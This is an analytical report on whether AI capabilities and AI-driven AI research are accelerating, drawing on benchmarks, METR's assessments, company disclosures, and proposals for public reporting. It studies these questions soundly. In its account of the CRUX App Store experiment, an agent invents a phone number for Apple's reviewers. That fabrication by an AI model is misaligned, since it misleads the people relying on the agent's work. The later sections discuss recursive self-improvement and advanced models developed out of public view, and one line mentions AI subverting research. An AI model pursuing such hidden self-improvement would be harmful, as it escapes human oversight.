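Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, and GPT-5, released less than 14 months later, scores 150. At the slower rate, a 20-point gain would have taken more than three years.

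The date of the break is less certain. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. In METR's data, it found a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024.

There is little sign of a second break. Extending the faster trend to early September 2026 gives a score of about 165, with a 90% prediction interval of 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra came out that month and scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Epoch AI recalculates scores as it adds data, so this comparison could be off by about a point, but Astra would still be within the expected range. By January 1, 2027, the range will be 166 to 176. A model above 176 would suggest a new acceleration, but a score that high would occur by chance about one time in 20, so two or three such models in a row would be much better evidence.

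The 2024 break was a departure in capability, but it isn't evidence of the loop in *AI 2027*, because human researchers developed reasoning models. It could also be temporary. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the faster trend, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once such training uses a sizable share of computing power and that share can no longer grow as quickly. Growth in the ECI hadn't slowed by September.

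One recent result is far above the previous trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests how well the model does when it can't write out its reasoning before answering. It puts Astra's horizon at about 30 minutes, which the same researchers had not expected until the end of the decade. If the result holds for other models, it would be a break in one specific ability. So far it covers only Astra, whose overall ECI score is on trend.

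### The rise on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems by expert mathematicians. A problem in its hardest group, Tier 4, can take a specialist several days. In October 2025 GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Less than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6%, or 40 of 41 problems.

Part of this rise came from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI had badly underestimated this share in an earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, which reported known uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. The corrections raised scores but left rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed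 errors in 42% of problems*.

Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven. If it had marked right answers wrong on all 19, a perfect model could have scored only 62% on the old version, and GPT-5 Pro's 13% would be equivalent to about 21% on the new one. That would still leave a large rise, from about 21% to 98% in 11 months.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. That advantage can't explain most of the rise. Astra missed only one problem, so it solved nearly all of those OpenAI had never seen. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% without OpenAI's access. AI systems have also solved open problems in mathematics, which have no answer key.

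Even so, a rapid rise on one benchmark doesn't show that progress has accelerated. If ability grows steadily, the odds of solving a problem of a given difficulty multiply by the same factor in each period. Starting from 13%, a roughly fourfold increase in the odds every quarter gives scores of 13%, 38%, 71%, 91% and 98%. The score rises quickly and then levels off, even though ability grows at a constant rate. To detect an acceleration, researchers need tests that cover a wide range of difficulty or a supply of harder tests. Epoch AI's next test, FrontierMath Erdős, consists of 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026.

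### Do benchmarks measure the wrong kind of work?

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that benchmarks favor work that AI developers can easily train for. Researchers have to specify a benchmark task precisely and check the result automatically, and a developer can use the same check to reward a model during reinforcement learning. Scores then rise fastest on work that is easiest to check, and the accelerations Epoch AI found were indeed concentrated in mathematics and programming.

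METR's own research supports part of this argument. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work.

Old benchmarks can mislead even within the field they cover. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that its models might have seen these flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws discovered between June and August 2026.

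| Model | ExploitBench | Version with recent flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

The original test greatly overstated how well both models could handle unfamiliar flaws. It also understated Astra's progress, since a model can't score above 100%.

Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* concludes that short, text-only questions that are easy to grade no longer challenge the best models. Harder kinds of test still do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark based on a complex board game. In July, AI playing the game struggled to learn from experience, which people have to do in almost every job.

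Those who see benchmark trends as a sign of rapid change reply that the gap between tests and real work exists but is shrinking. This could mean that AI can do the same things in real work after a fixed delay, or that the gap itself is narrowing. METR found that time horizons grow at similar rates in several fields but start from different levels. If an agent's horizon on messy work is always one sixteenth of its horizon on METR's tasks, it is four doublings behind, or about 17 months at 129 days per doubling. The agent would reach each horizon on messy work 17 months after reaching it on METR's tasks, but the ratio would stay the same. For the gap itself to shrink, AI would have to improve faster on messy work than on clean tasks.

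The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to about 21% in a year, so agents are getting better at whole projects. That alone doesn't show that their performance on whole projects is catching up with their scores on other benchmarks, which also rose quickly.

### METR's trials with software developers

In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. AI slowed them down by 19%, as *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also notes. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterward they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

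This result is compatible with the time horizons of that period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models available, had a 50% horizon of about an hour, based on how long tasks take people new to the code. The developers in the trial had worked on their projects for years, so they were much faster than newcomers, and they also had to check and correct the AI's output.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks both estimates are probably too low, because some developers refused to join a study that would make them work without AI, and others held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

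Such refusals suggest that developers had come to value AI highly, but the first trial showed how wrong they could be about their own speed. METR is looking for measures that don't require anyone to give up AI, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions one, automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. Transcripts show what the agent did, but researchers still have to guess how long the developer would have taken alone. The trials provide some evidence that AI became more useful to experts during 2025, but they can't show how useful it is now.

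### Testing agents in the real world

Kapoor and colleagues propose "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give an agent one long task in a realistic setting and study how it performs. Seventeen researchers with differing expectations about AI have formed a project, CRUX, to run such tests regularly.

In the first CRUX experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Publishing the app was harder than writing the code, since the agent had to sign the app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and pass its review. The agent succeeded, but it forgot where the correct login details were stored and invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A person had to step in because of one of these errors.

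The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and the agent spent nearly all the rest checking the app's status. At $25 each, one person could submit thousands of apps, so Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple about possible spam a month before they published.

Other open-world evaluations had similarly mixed results. An Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 on having Claude write a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. At the software company Cursor, hundreds of AI agents worked for a week on a web browser of more than a million lines of code, but it could display only simple websites.

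A single success doesn't show how often an agent would succeed. Researchers can also step in to help, which makes sense when they want to find the limits of an agent's ability but makes results hard to compare. One app is therefore a weak indicator of a break. It would be more useful to repeat the experiment with each new generation of agents and record the cost, the errors and the number of times a person had to help. If those numbers fell faster than benchmark scores rose, that would be direct evidence that the gap was shrinking.

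### What a steeper trend means for the economy

Faster progress brings new AI abilities sooner, but it doesn't by itself shorten the time firms need to adopt them. Suppose AI starts to change an industry once its time horizon reaches a working month, or about 167 hours. The time horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, so it would have to double 3.8 times. The table shows the total wait from that date if adoption then takes one year or ten.

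| Doubling time | Wait for the ability | Total if adoption takes 1 year | Total if adoption takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2.0 years | 3.0 years | 12.0 years |
| 129 days | 1.3 years | 2.3 years | 11.3 years |
| 89 days | 0.9 years | 1.9 years | 10.9 years |

Even the fastest trend shortens the wait for the economic effect by only about 9% if adoption takes ten years, but by more than a third if it takes one year. How much a steeper capability trend matters therefore depends on how quickly AI is adopted, which the two sides disagree about and benchmarks don't measure.

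A steeper trend is still some evidence against the normal technology view, because it makes it more likely that somebody will deploy strong AGI within the next decade, and both camps agree that deployment would refute the view. A long stall in capabilities would be stronger evidence for the view, because *AI 2027* depends on continued progress, while Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis allows for either progress or a stall.

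More capable agents could also speed up adoption by doing some of that work themselves. Publishing an app through Apple's review process is a small example of such work, which mathematics benchmarks don't test.

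## Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI is probably speeding up research at some leading AI companies, but estimates of the effect on overall progress range from almost nothing to nearly threefold. Nobody has yet shown that the speed-up is self-reinforcing.

Forecasters who think a discontinuous transition is near watch this indicator most closely, because it changes first in scenarios such as *AI 2027*. The idea of AI that improves itself dates back to at least 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good in its account of a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. It also notes that OpenAI now aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

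### From lines of code to faster progress

People call four different numbers "the speed-up from AI". The share of code that AI writes is the easiest to collect and usually sounds the most impressive. The time AI saves each researcher is a better guide, but still a weak one to how fast research advances, which the progress multiplier measures. The actual rate of AI progress also depends on computing power, so it can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI's help.

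Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, explains why a large gain on part of the work can yield a small gain overall:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Share of work AI speeds up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
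| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI helps with only half of the work, even infinitely fast AI can't do more than double the overall speed. But if AI is 100 times faster at 90% of the work, extending its help to 99% raises the overall speed-up from about 9 times to about 50 times. Slow progress during partial automation is therefore weak evidence about what would happen near full automation.

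Suppose AI writes 90% of a company's code. Coding used to take 40% of a researcher's time, and AI makes it five times faster.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | | 90% |
| Researcher's speed | 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 5) | 1.47 times as fast |
| Progress multiplier | √1.47 | 1.21 |
| Rate of AI progress | 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.21 | 1.11 times as fast |

The square root comes from a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the model treats labor and computing power for experiments as equally important. Doubling only the labor then multiplies research output by √2, or about 1.4. The last row follows *AI 2027* in attributing half of ordinary AI progress to growth in computing power, which faster researchers don't affect. A company could truthfully report that AI writes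 90% of its code while its models improve only 11% faster.

People do more of the tasks that become easier, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that their mix of work stays the same. One workshop participant from an AI company was using internal tools to generate about a thousand new environments for training models by reinforcement learning. Counting the hours he would have needed to build them by hand would greatly exaggerate the benefit, because he would never have built most of them.

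### Four models of automated research

Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants often misunderstood one another because they imagined automation working in different ways. The workshop report describes four models of automation, which imply different values for things a company could measure.

| Model | Share of research AI does | What researchers do | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
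| Explosion | Rises to 100% | Less and less, eventually almost nothing | A boost of perhaps 20% grows to 10-fold, 100-fold and 1,000-fold |
| Fizzle | Keeps rising | Less and less | Levels off early, because extra research yields too little improvement |
| Amdahl's law | Stops short of 100% | The tasks AI can't do, such as devising whole research programs | Faster, but limited by those tasks |
| Expanding pie | Rises for existing tasks, while new ones keep appearing | New kinds of work that AI can't yet do | Possibly very fast, with people still central |

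The explosion and fizzle models predict the same rise in the share of research that AI does, so only the pace of progress can distinguish them. Researchers' daily work would distinguish the expanding pie model from the explosion model, because an explosion doesn't require new jobs for people. All four models predict more automation and somewhat faster progress early on, which is one reason workshop participants doubted that new evidence would settle the dispute.

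To judge how far automation has gone, the workshop report ranks research tasks roughly from easiest to hardest to automate. Software and hardware engineering comes first, such as fixing bugs and managing clusters of chips. Conducting experiments comes second, including gathering and analyzing data. Ideation is third, which means proposing experiments and working out what their results imply. Strategy and leadership come last, which means choosing a direction and deciding which projects get resources.

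As of January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of several benchmarks for engineering, a few for experiments and none for the two highest rungs, ideation and strategy. Good evidence about strategy might appear only shortly before full automation, so they suggest watching how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next. Chan and colleagues cite some early evidence about ideation, from an experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks and sometimes beat human experts. Choosing between two ideas is easier than having a good one, though. OpenAI's staff were still setting its research priorities in August 2026.

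### What companies could measure

Company records show what AI actually does for research, beyond the potential that benchmarks measure. Chan and colleagues propose several measures that companies could take from these records, five of which directly concern the pace and extent of automation.

| Measure | Sign of automation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency: the yearly fall in computing power needed to reach a given score | Large gains that last | Better data, larger training runs |
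| Researchers' time, logged by software | Hours move from coding and analysis to directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| Number of researchers, by team and seniority | Fewer people do the same amount of research | Funding, the labor market |
| Distribution of computing power | More of it runs AI agents inside the company, relative to serving customers | Cheaper models, weak customer demand |
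| Capital share: computing as a percentage of research spending | The percentage rises as AI replaces labor | Chip prices, larger training runs, waste |

Compute efficiency is the only one of the five that directly measures progress. If a benchmark score took 100 units of computing power last year and takes 50 this year, efficiency has doubled. But some improvements raise efficiency more at larger scales. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind most language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A company that bought more chips could therefore measure faster gains in efficiency without any new ideas.

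Researcher headcount is hard to interpret because it could keep rising until just before full automation and then collapse. If AI does most tasks, the remaining human tasks limit the whole company's output, so the company has good reason to hire more people for them. The capital share is also hard to interpret, because it can rise without any automation. A company that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff and other costs has a capital share of 80%. If chip prices doubled and nothing else changed, the share would rise to 89%.

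The measures are more useful together. If efficiency gains sped up while headcount stayed flat and researchers spent more of their day directing agents, automation would be a likely cause. Most of these measures would still show automation only after it had happened.

Staff surveys are quicker but less reliable. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and question framing. An earlier METR trial with software developers showed that people can believe AI speeds them up while it slows them down.

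### Conflicting readings from three companies

In 2026 the public got unusually detailed information about the pace of progress inside three leading companies.

| Company | Measure | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal capability index | Rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Pretraining loss | Falling about 7 times as fast since February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Internal capability index | Rising at a steady rate as of October 2026 |

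The Anthropic figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the estimate as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it mostly covers well-specified tasks and may be a poor measure of messier work.

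When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. Earlier data may have understated how good Anthropic's models were, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Outsiders can do little to check either explanation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

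OpenAI published a different measure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's loss as log-perplexity, usually defined as the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to each piece of text that actually came next. By that definition, a loss of 0.91 means the model assigned the correct next piece a typical probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

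*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data for OpenAI's models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, whereas standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

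Loss has two advantages as an indicator. OpenAI measured every model on the same text, taken from its own code and kept out of training. Loss also has no pass mark, so it doesn't saturate as suddenly as a benchmark does. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. A company could therefore make its models much more useful without reducing their loss. A sevenfold change in the slope of loss also doesn't mean that OpenAI's research, or the usefulness of its models, is advancing seven times faster.

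Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment. These findings are unsurprising given Amdahl's law, because people can remain the bottleneck even when AI writes most of the code.

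In an interview published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements could both be true if the effect appeared only in the newest models, or if AI's help replaced gains that would otherwise have come from people. Still, an executive's judgment is weaker evidence than a measured trend. An update to the October index would better show whether anything had changed.

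### How large is the progress multiplier?

METR's estimate covers overall progress, so measuring the effect on research requires separating the gains due to better algorithms from those due to more computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If computing power also grew fourfold a year, the combined effect would equal a 24-fold annual increase in computing power. Algorithms would then account for 56% of progress (ln 6 ÷ ln 24), close to the half that *AI 2027* assumes.

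Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks the share is larger. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, fewer than outsiders typically assumed. This doesn't show that AI found the better algorithms, since people can find them too. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

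If half of progress comes from computing power and that half doesn't speed up, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If algorithms account for 80% of progress, it has to grow only 2.25-fold. But some of the increase may have causes other than AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, and calls that judgment substantially uncertain. With half of progress coming from algorithms, the progress multiplier is:

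progress multiplier = (0.5 + *x*) ÷ (0.5 + 0.2 × *x*)

Here *x* is the increase in the overall rate, so *x* is 0.9 if progress is 1.9 times as fast. The top of the fraction is algorithmic progress with AI's help, and the bottom is what it would be without that help.

| Overall progress compared with the earlier rate | Implied progress multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 |
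| 1.9 times | 2.1 |
| 2.9 times | 2.7 |

METR's main estimate implies a multiplier of about 2, while *AI 2027* gives 4 for March 2027. In Cotra's square-root model, a multiplier of 2.1 requires AI to make researchers more than four times as productive.

Cotra herself thinks the productivity gain is larger, perhaps tenfold. She starts with a four- to ninefold gain and raises it because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labor. She compares a tenfold gain to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, which is close to her estimate, but their reports have the same weaknesses as other surveys.

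A doubling of overall progress is also a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which describes AI progress as dramatically accelerated once capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put AI's effect on research at less than a factor of 2, while the private version called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its stock market filing this fall, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. The data can't show which is right, because the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's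 models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

### Is AI the cause?

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. Hiring is an unlikely explanation too. In the square-root model, tripling research output through staff alone would take nine times as many researchers, on top of normal growth. In practice it would take more, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. If chips for experiments were the only cause, they would also have to increase ninefold beyond the old trend. Smaller increases in both staff and chips could explain part of the acceleration, though, because growing each by 50% more than usual would raise research output by 50%.

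A one-time discovery is harder to rule out. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, the industry as a whole has sped up only once, which fits the lack of a second break in Epoch AI's index.

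METR agrees that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it disagrees about why progress has stayed fast. Its reasons are redacted, so outsiders have to rely on the shape of the curve. But OpenAI's experience shows that a gain from reinforcement learning can keep a trend steep for well over a year.

The curve is evidence against a single jump in ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit one jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same trend before and after. Adding the unreleased models that METR examined makes this explanation hard to defend. But a jump combined with a steeper trend fits well. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Part of the measured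 1.9 could therefore come from one unusually good model.

Reinforcement learning can't explain OpenAI's results, because pretraining loss doesn't depend on it, but a backlog of human research might. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, almost exactly when the loss curve bends, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

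The figures give this explanation some support. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line falls over the whole period before the bend. So OpenAI's pretraining must have improved slowly after GPT-4, and a recovery from a slow period looks steep. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.15 in roughly three and a half years, or about 0.04 a year, which is twice the rate before the bend, not seven times. If a backlog caused the recent fall, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the stored ideas and spare chips. If it continued at 0.156 a year through 2027, gw's explanation would become much less plausible.

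A company could test whether its newest model speeds up research by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a month before the rest. If the first group's experiments produced larger efficiency gains with the same number of chips, the model would be the likely reason. The test would miss benefits that spread between teams, such as better shared software.

### What a self-sustaining loop would look like

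AI can double the pace of research without starting an explosion. The loop sustains itself only if each improvement in AI adds more research capacity than the next improvement requires. Suppose a company keeps its chips and staff constant. Every time it doubles its algorithmic efficiency, its AI does *k* times as much useful research per month, but the next doubling takes *d* times as much research. Then:

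time for next doubling = time for last doubling × *d* ÷ *k*

| Doubling | Months if *k* = 2 and *d* = 1.6 | Months if *k* = 1.6 and *d* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Third | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| Fourth | 3.1 | 11.7 |
| Fifth | 2.5 | 14.6 |

The first case is CSET's explosion model and the second is its fizzle. AI might do all of the research in both.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) applies METR's findings to each part of this loop. Better AI has added much more research labor than Davidson expected, which points to a higher *k*. The pace of progress roughly doubled without a shortage of chips, so he thinks the strongest claims about computing bottlenecks are wrong. But a bottleneck could still appear later, and it would lower *k*. Some of the acceleration also happened because progress was easier than expected, which suggests a lower *d*, though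 only slightly lower if AI's labor caused most of the speed-up. He now considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely, but far from inevitable.

The clearest sign of a feedback loop in AI research would be a trend that keeps getting steeper while chips and staff grow no faster than before. A trend that steepens only once isn't enough, because a one-time discovery could also cause that. By dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's index now rises by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. A one-time discovery would no longer be a good explanation if the index rose by 40 points over the next year and 60 over the year after, with no matching surge in computing power.

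In a feedback loop, progress should speed up some months after researchers start using a better model, because they need time to run experiments and train a successor. If progress sped up before they were using the better model, something else caused it. Other companies should show the same pattern once their models reach a similar level, which makes Google DeepMind's steady index a useful comparison.

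Real companies add chips over time, which could hide the limits of the feedback loop of AI improving AI. Davidson notes that some new algorithms may work only at larger scales, as the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM suggests. If so, research could accelerate as long as a company kept adding chips and slow down when it stopped, even if AI was doing all the work.

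## What could happen inside AI companies without outsiders seeing it?

An AI company could double the speed of its research, and the public might not find out for months. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, and no law in force requires them to publish how much those models speed up research. Most of what outsiders know in late 2026 comes from what companies chose to release and from a few independent evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have let in.

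### How a transition could begin unseen

Internal deployment is a company's own use of its models, often before or without public release. Toner and colleagues found that AI researchers often start working with a new model before the public can. They expect a company to hold its best model back for longer if automated research becomes important to its competitive advantage. In the *AI 2027* scenario, as Mogensen and Stockton describe it, the leading company gets so far ahead that it can release products only slightly better than its competitors' and keep its most advanced models secret. Public benchmarks would then test an older model, and economic statistics, which already lag, would reflect the effects of an even older one.

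A constant delay would hide an acceleration only for a while, because public scores would follow the same curve some months later. A delay that keeps growing can hide the acceleration itself:

public pace = internal pace × (1 − months of delay added each month)

Suppose a company starts making progress twice as fast, but its delay before release grows by half a month every month. The progress outsiders see then continues at 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 times the old pace. The table measures progress in months of work at the old pace.

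| Months since the speed-up | Internal progress | Public progress | Release delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 months |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 months |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 4 months |
| 12 | 24 | 12 | 6 months |

After a year, outsiders would still see the old trend, but the company's internal models would be a year of ordinary progress ahead of it.

Competition makes it hard for a company to keep holding back its best model. The company loses customers to any rival that releases its own, and it still has to pay for its data centers. Holding back makes more sense when a company has a large lead, or when all the leading companies delay their releases for the same reason.

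A mild version of the problem already exists at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, including the company's latest internal models raised the estimate of its speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

### Known gaps

Companies rarely announce when their staff start using a model, so most of the dated examples come from companies that wanted to publicize a result early. OpenAI announced its o3 model, with record test scores, on December 20, 2024, and released it almost four months later, on April 16, 2025. On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't plan to release a model that good at mathematics for many months.

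A company can delay a model's public release for reasons other than hiding its progress. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it gave access only to selected organizations because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. Companies also have their models for longer than the announcement dates suggest, since staff must have been using them beforehand.

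Toner and colleagues list the gap between internal and public models among the easiest indicators to collect now. A company would only have to publish two dates for each model.

### What outsiders can observe

Without those dates, outsiders have to rely on indirect signs.

| Signal | What might suggest automated research | Why it is weak alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | A company stops hiring junior research engineers | AI could take over their work before hiring changes, and companies also cut hiring to save money |
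| Chip purchases | Computing power grows much faster than sales | The chips could be for training, or for customers the company expects later |
| Energy use | Data centers draw more power than customer demand explains | A power meter can't distinguish a chatbot from an automated researcher |
| Release cadence | Long silences, then unusually large improvements | Safety testing, high running costs or a failed model can also delay a release |
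| Staff statements | Researchers report that AI does most of their work | They can misjudge their own speed, and many own shares in the company |

Outsiders can learn somewhat more by combining the signals. Chan and colleagues suggest that nonprofits use public sources to estimate how many researchers companies employ and how they divide their computing power. If a company bought many more chips while its sales and number of researchers stayed flat, automated research would be one of the likelier explanations, though a very large training run would look similar.

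Staff statements proved more useful in 2026 than many outsiders had assumed. Mowshowitz points out that people inside the companies had been warning of fast progress for some time before METR confirmed a speed-up at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, follows the field closely but still underestimated the change from outside, expecting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

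### Three ways to disclose more

Cotra wants companies to publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, whether or not they have a product to launch. A company could not then hide its progress by delaying a release. The schedule would matter more as research sped up. A score that is four months old when published misses four months of progress at the old pace, but the equivalent of eight months if the pace has doubled. Companies would also have to keep replacing tests that their models had mastered.

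Companies could also give sensitive figures, such as AI's effect on productivity, to an independent organization that would publish only an industry-wide number. Cotra doubts that this would keep companies anonymous, because there are so few leading ones. An average can also hide a large speed-up at one company. If research at three companies were 1, 1 and 4 times as fast as before, the published average would be 2, which looks like a moderate speed-up everywhere. A company that knew its own figure was 1 could still work out that the other two added up to 5.

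Companies could also report in confidence to a government agency, as banks report to a central bank. Chan and colleagues consider this suitable for data on how companies divide their computing power, how much of their research budget goes to computing, how they use AI in major decisions, and how often AI systems subvert the research process. Toner and colleagues suggest combining detailed reports to the government with more general ones to the public. The United States could start with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's voluntary partnerships with companies, or compel disclosure under existing laws such as the Defense Production Act.

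Legally requiring companies to disclose information has drawbacks, however. Some workshop participants with government experience said that AI companies already share information informally and willingly. A strict legal duty could lead companies to have their lawyers check everything first, and the list of required figures could become outdated as research methods change.

### Should the public see the data?

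Cotra prefers public disclosure to confidential reporting. Nobody yet knows which indicators matter most, so she thinks interpreting them will require open scientific debate. A small agency with few technical staff might not understand the data in time, and if it did raise an alarm, the public and other officials would have no way to check it. She compares this to the COVID-19 pandemic and asks how governments could have persuaded people to accept strict measures if only officials had been able to see the infection data.

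Both sides of the wider dispute share her concern. In their joint statement, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) agree that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. They want the public to learn about the latest capability trends quickly, even if AI never improves itself recursively.

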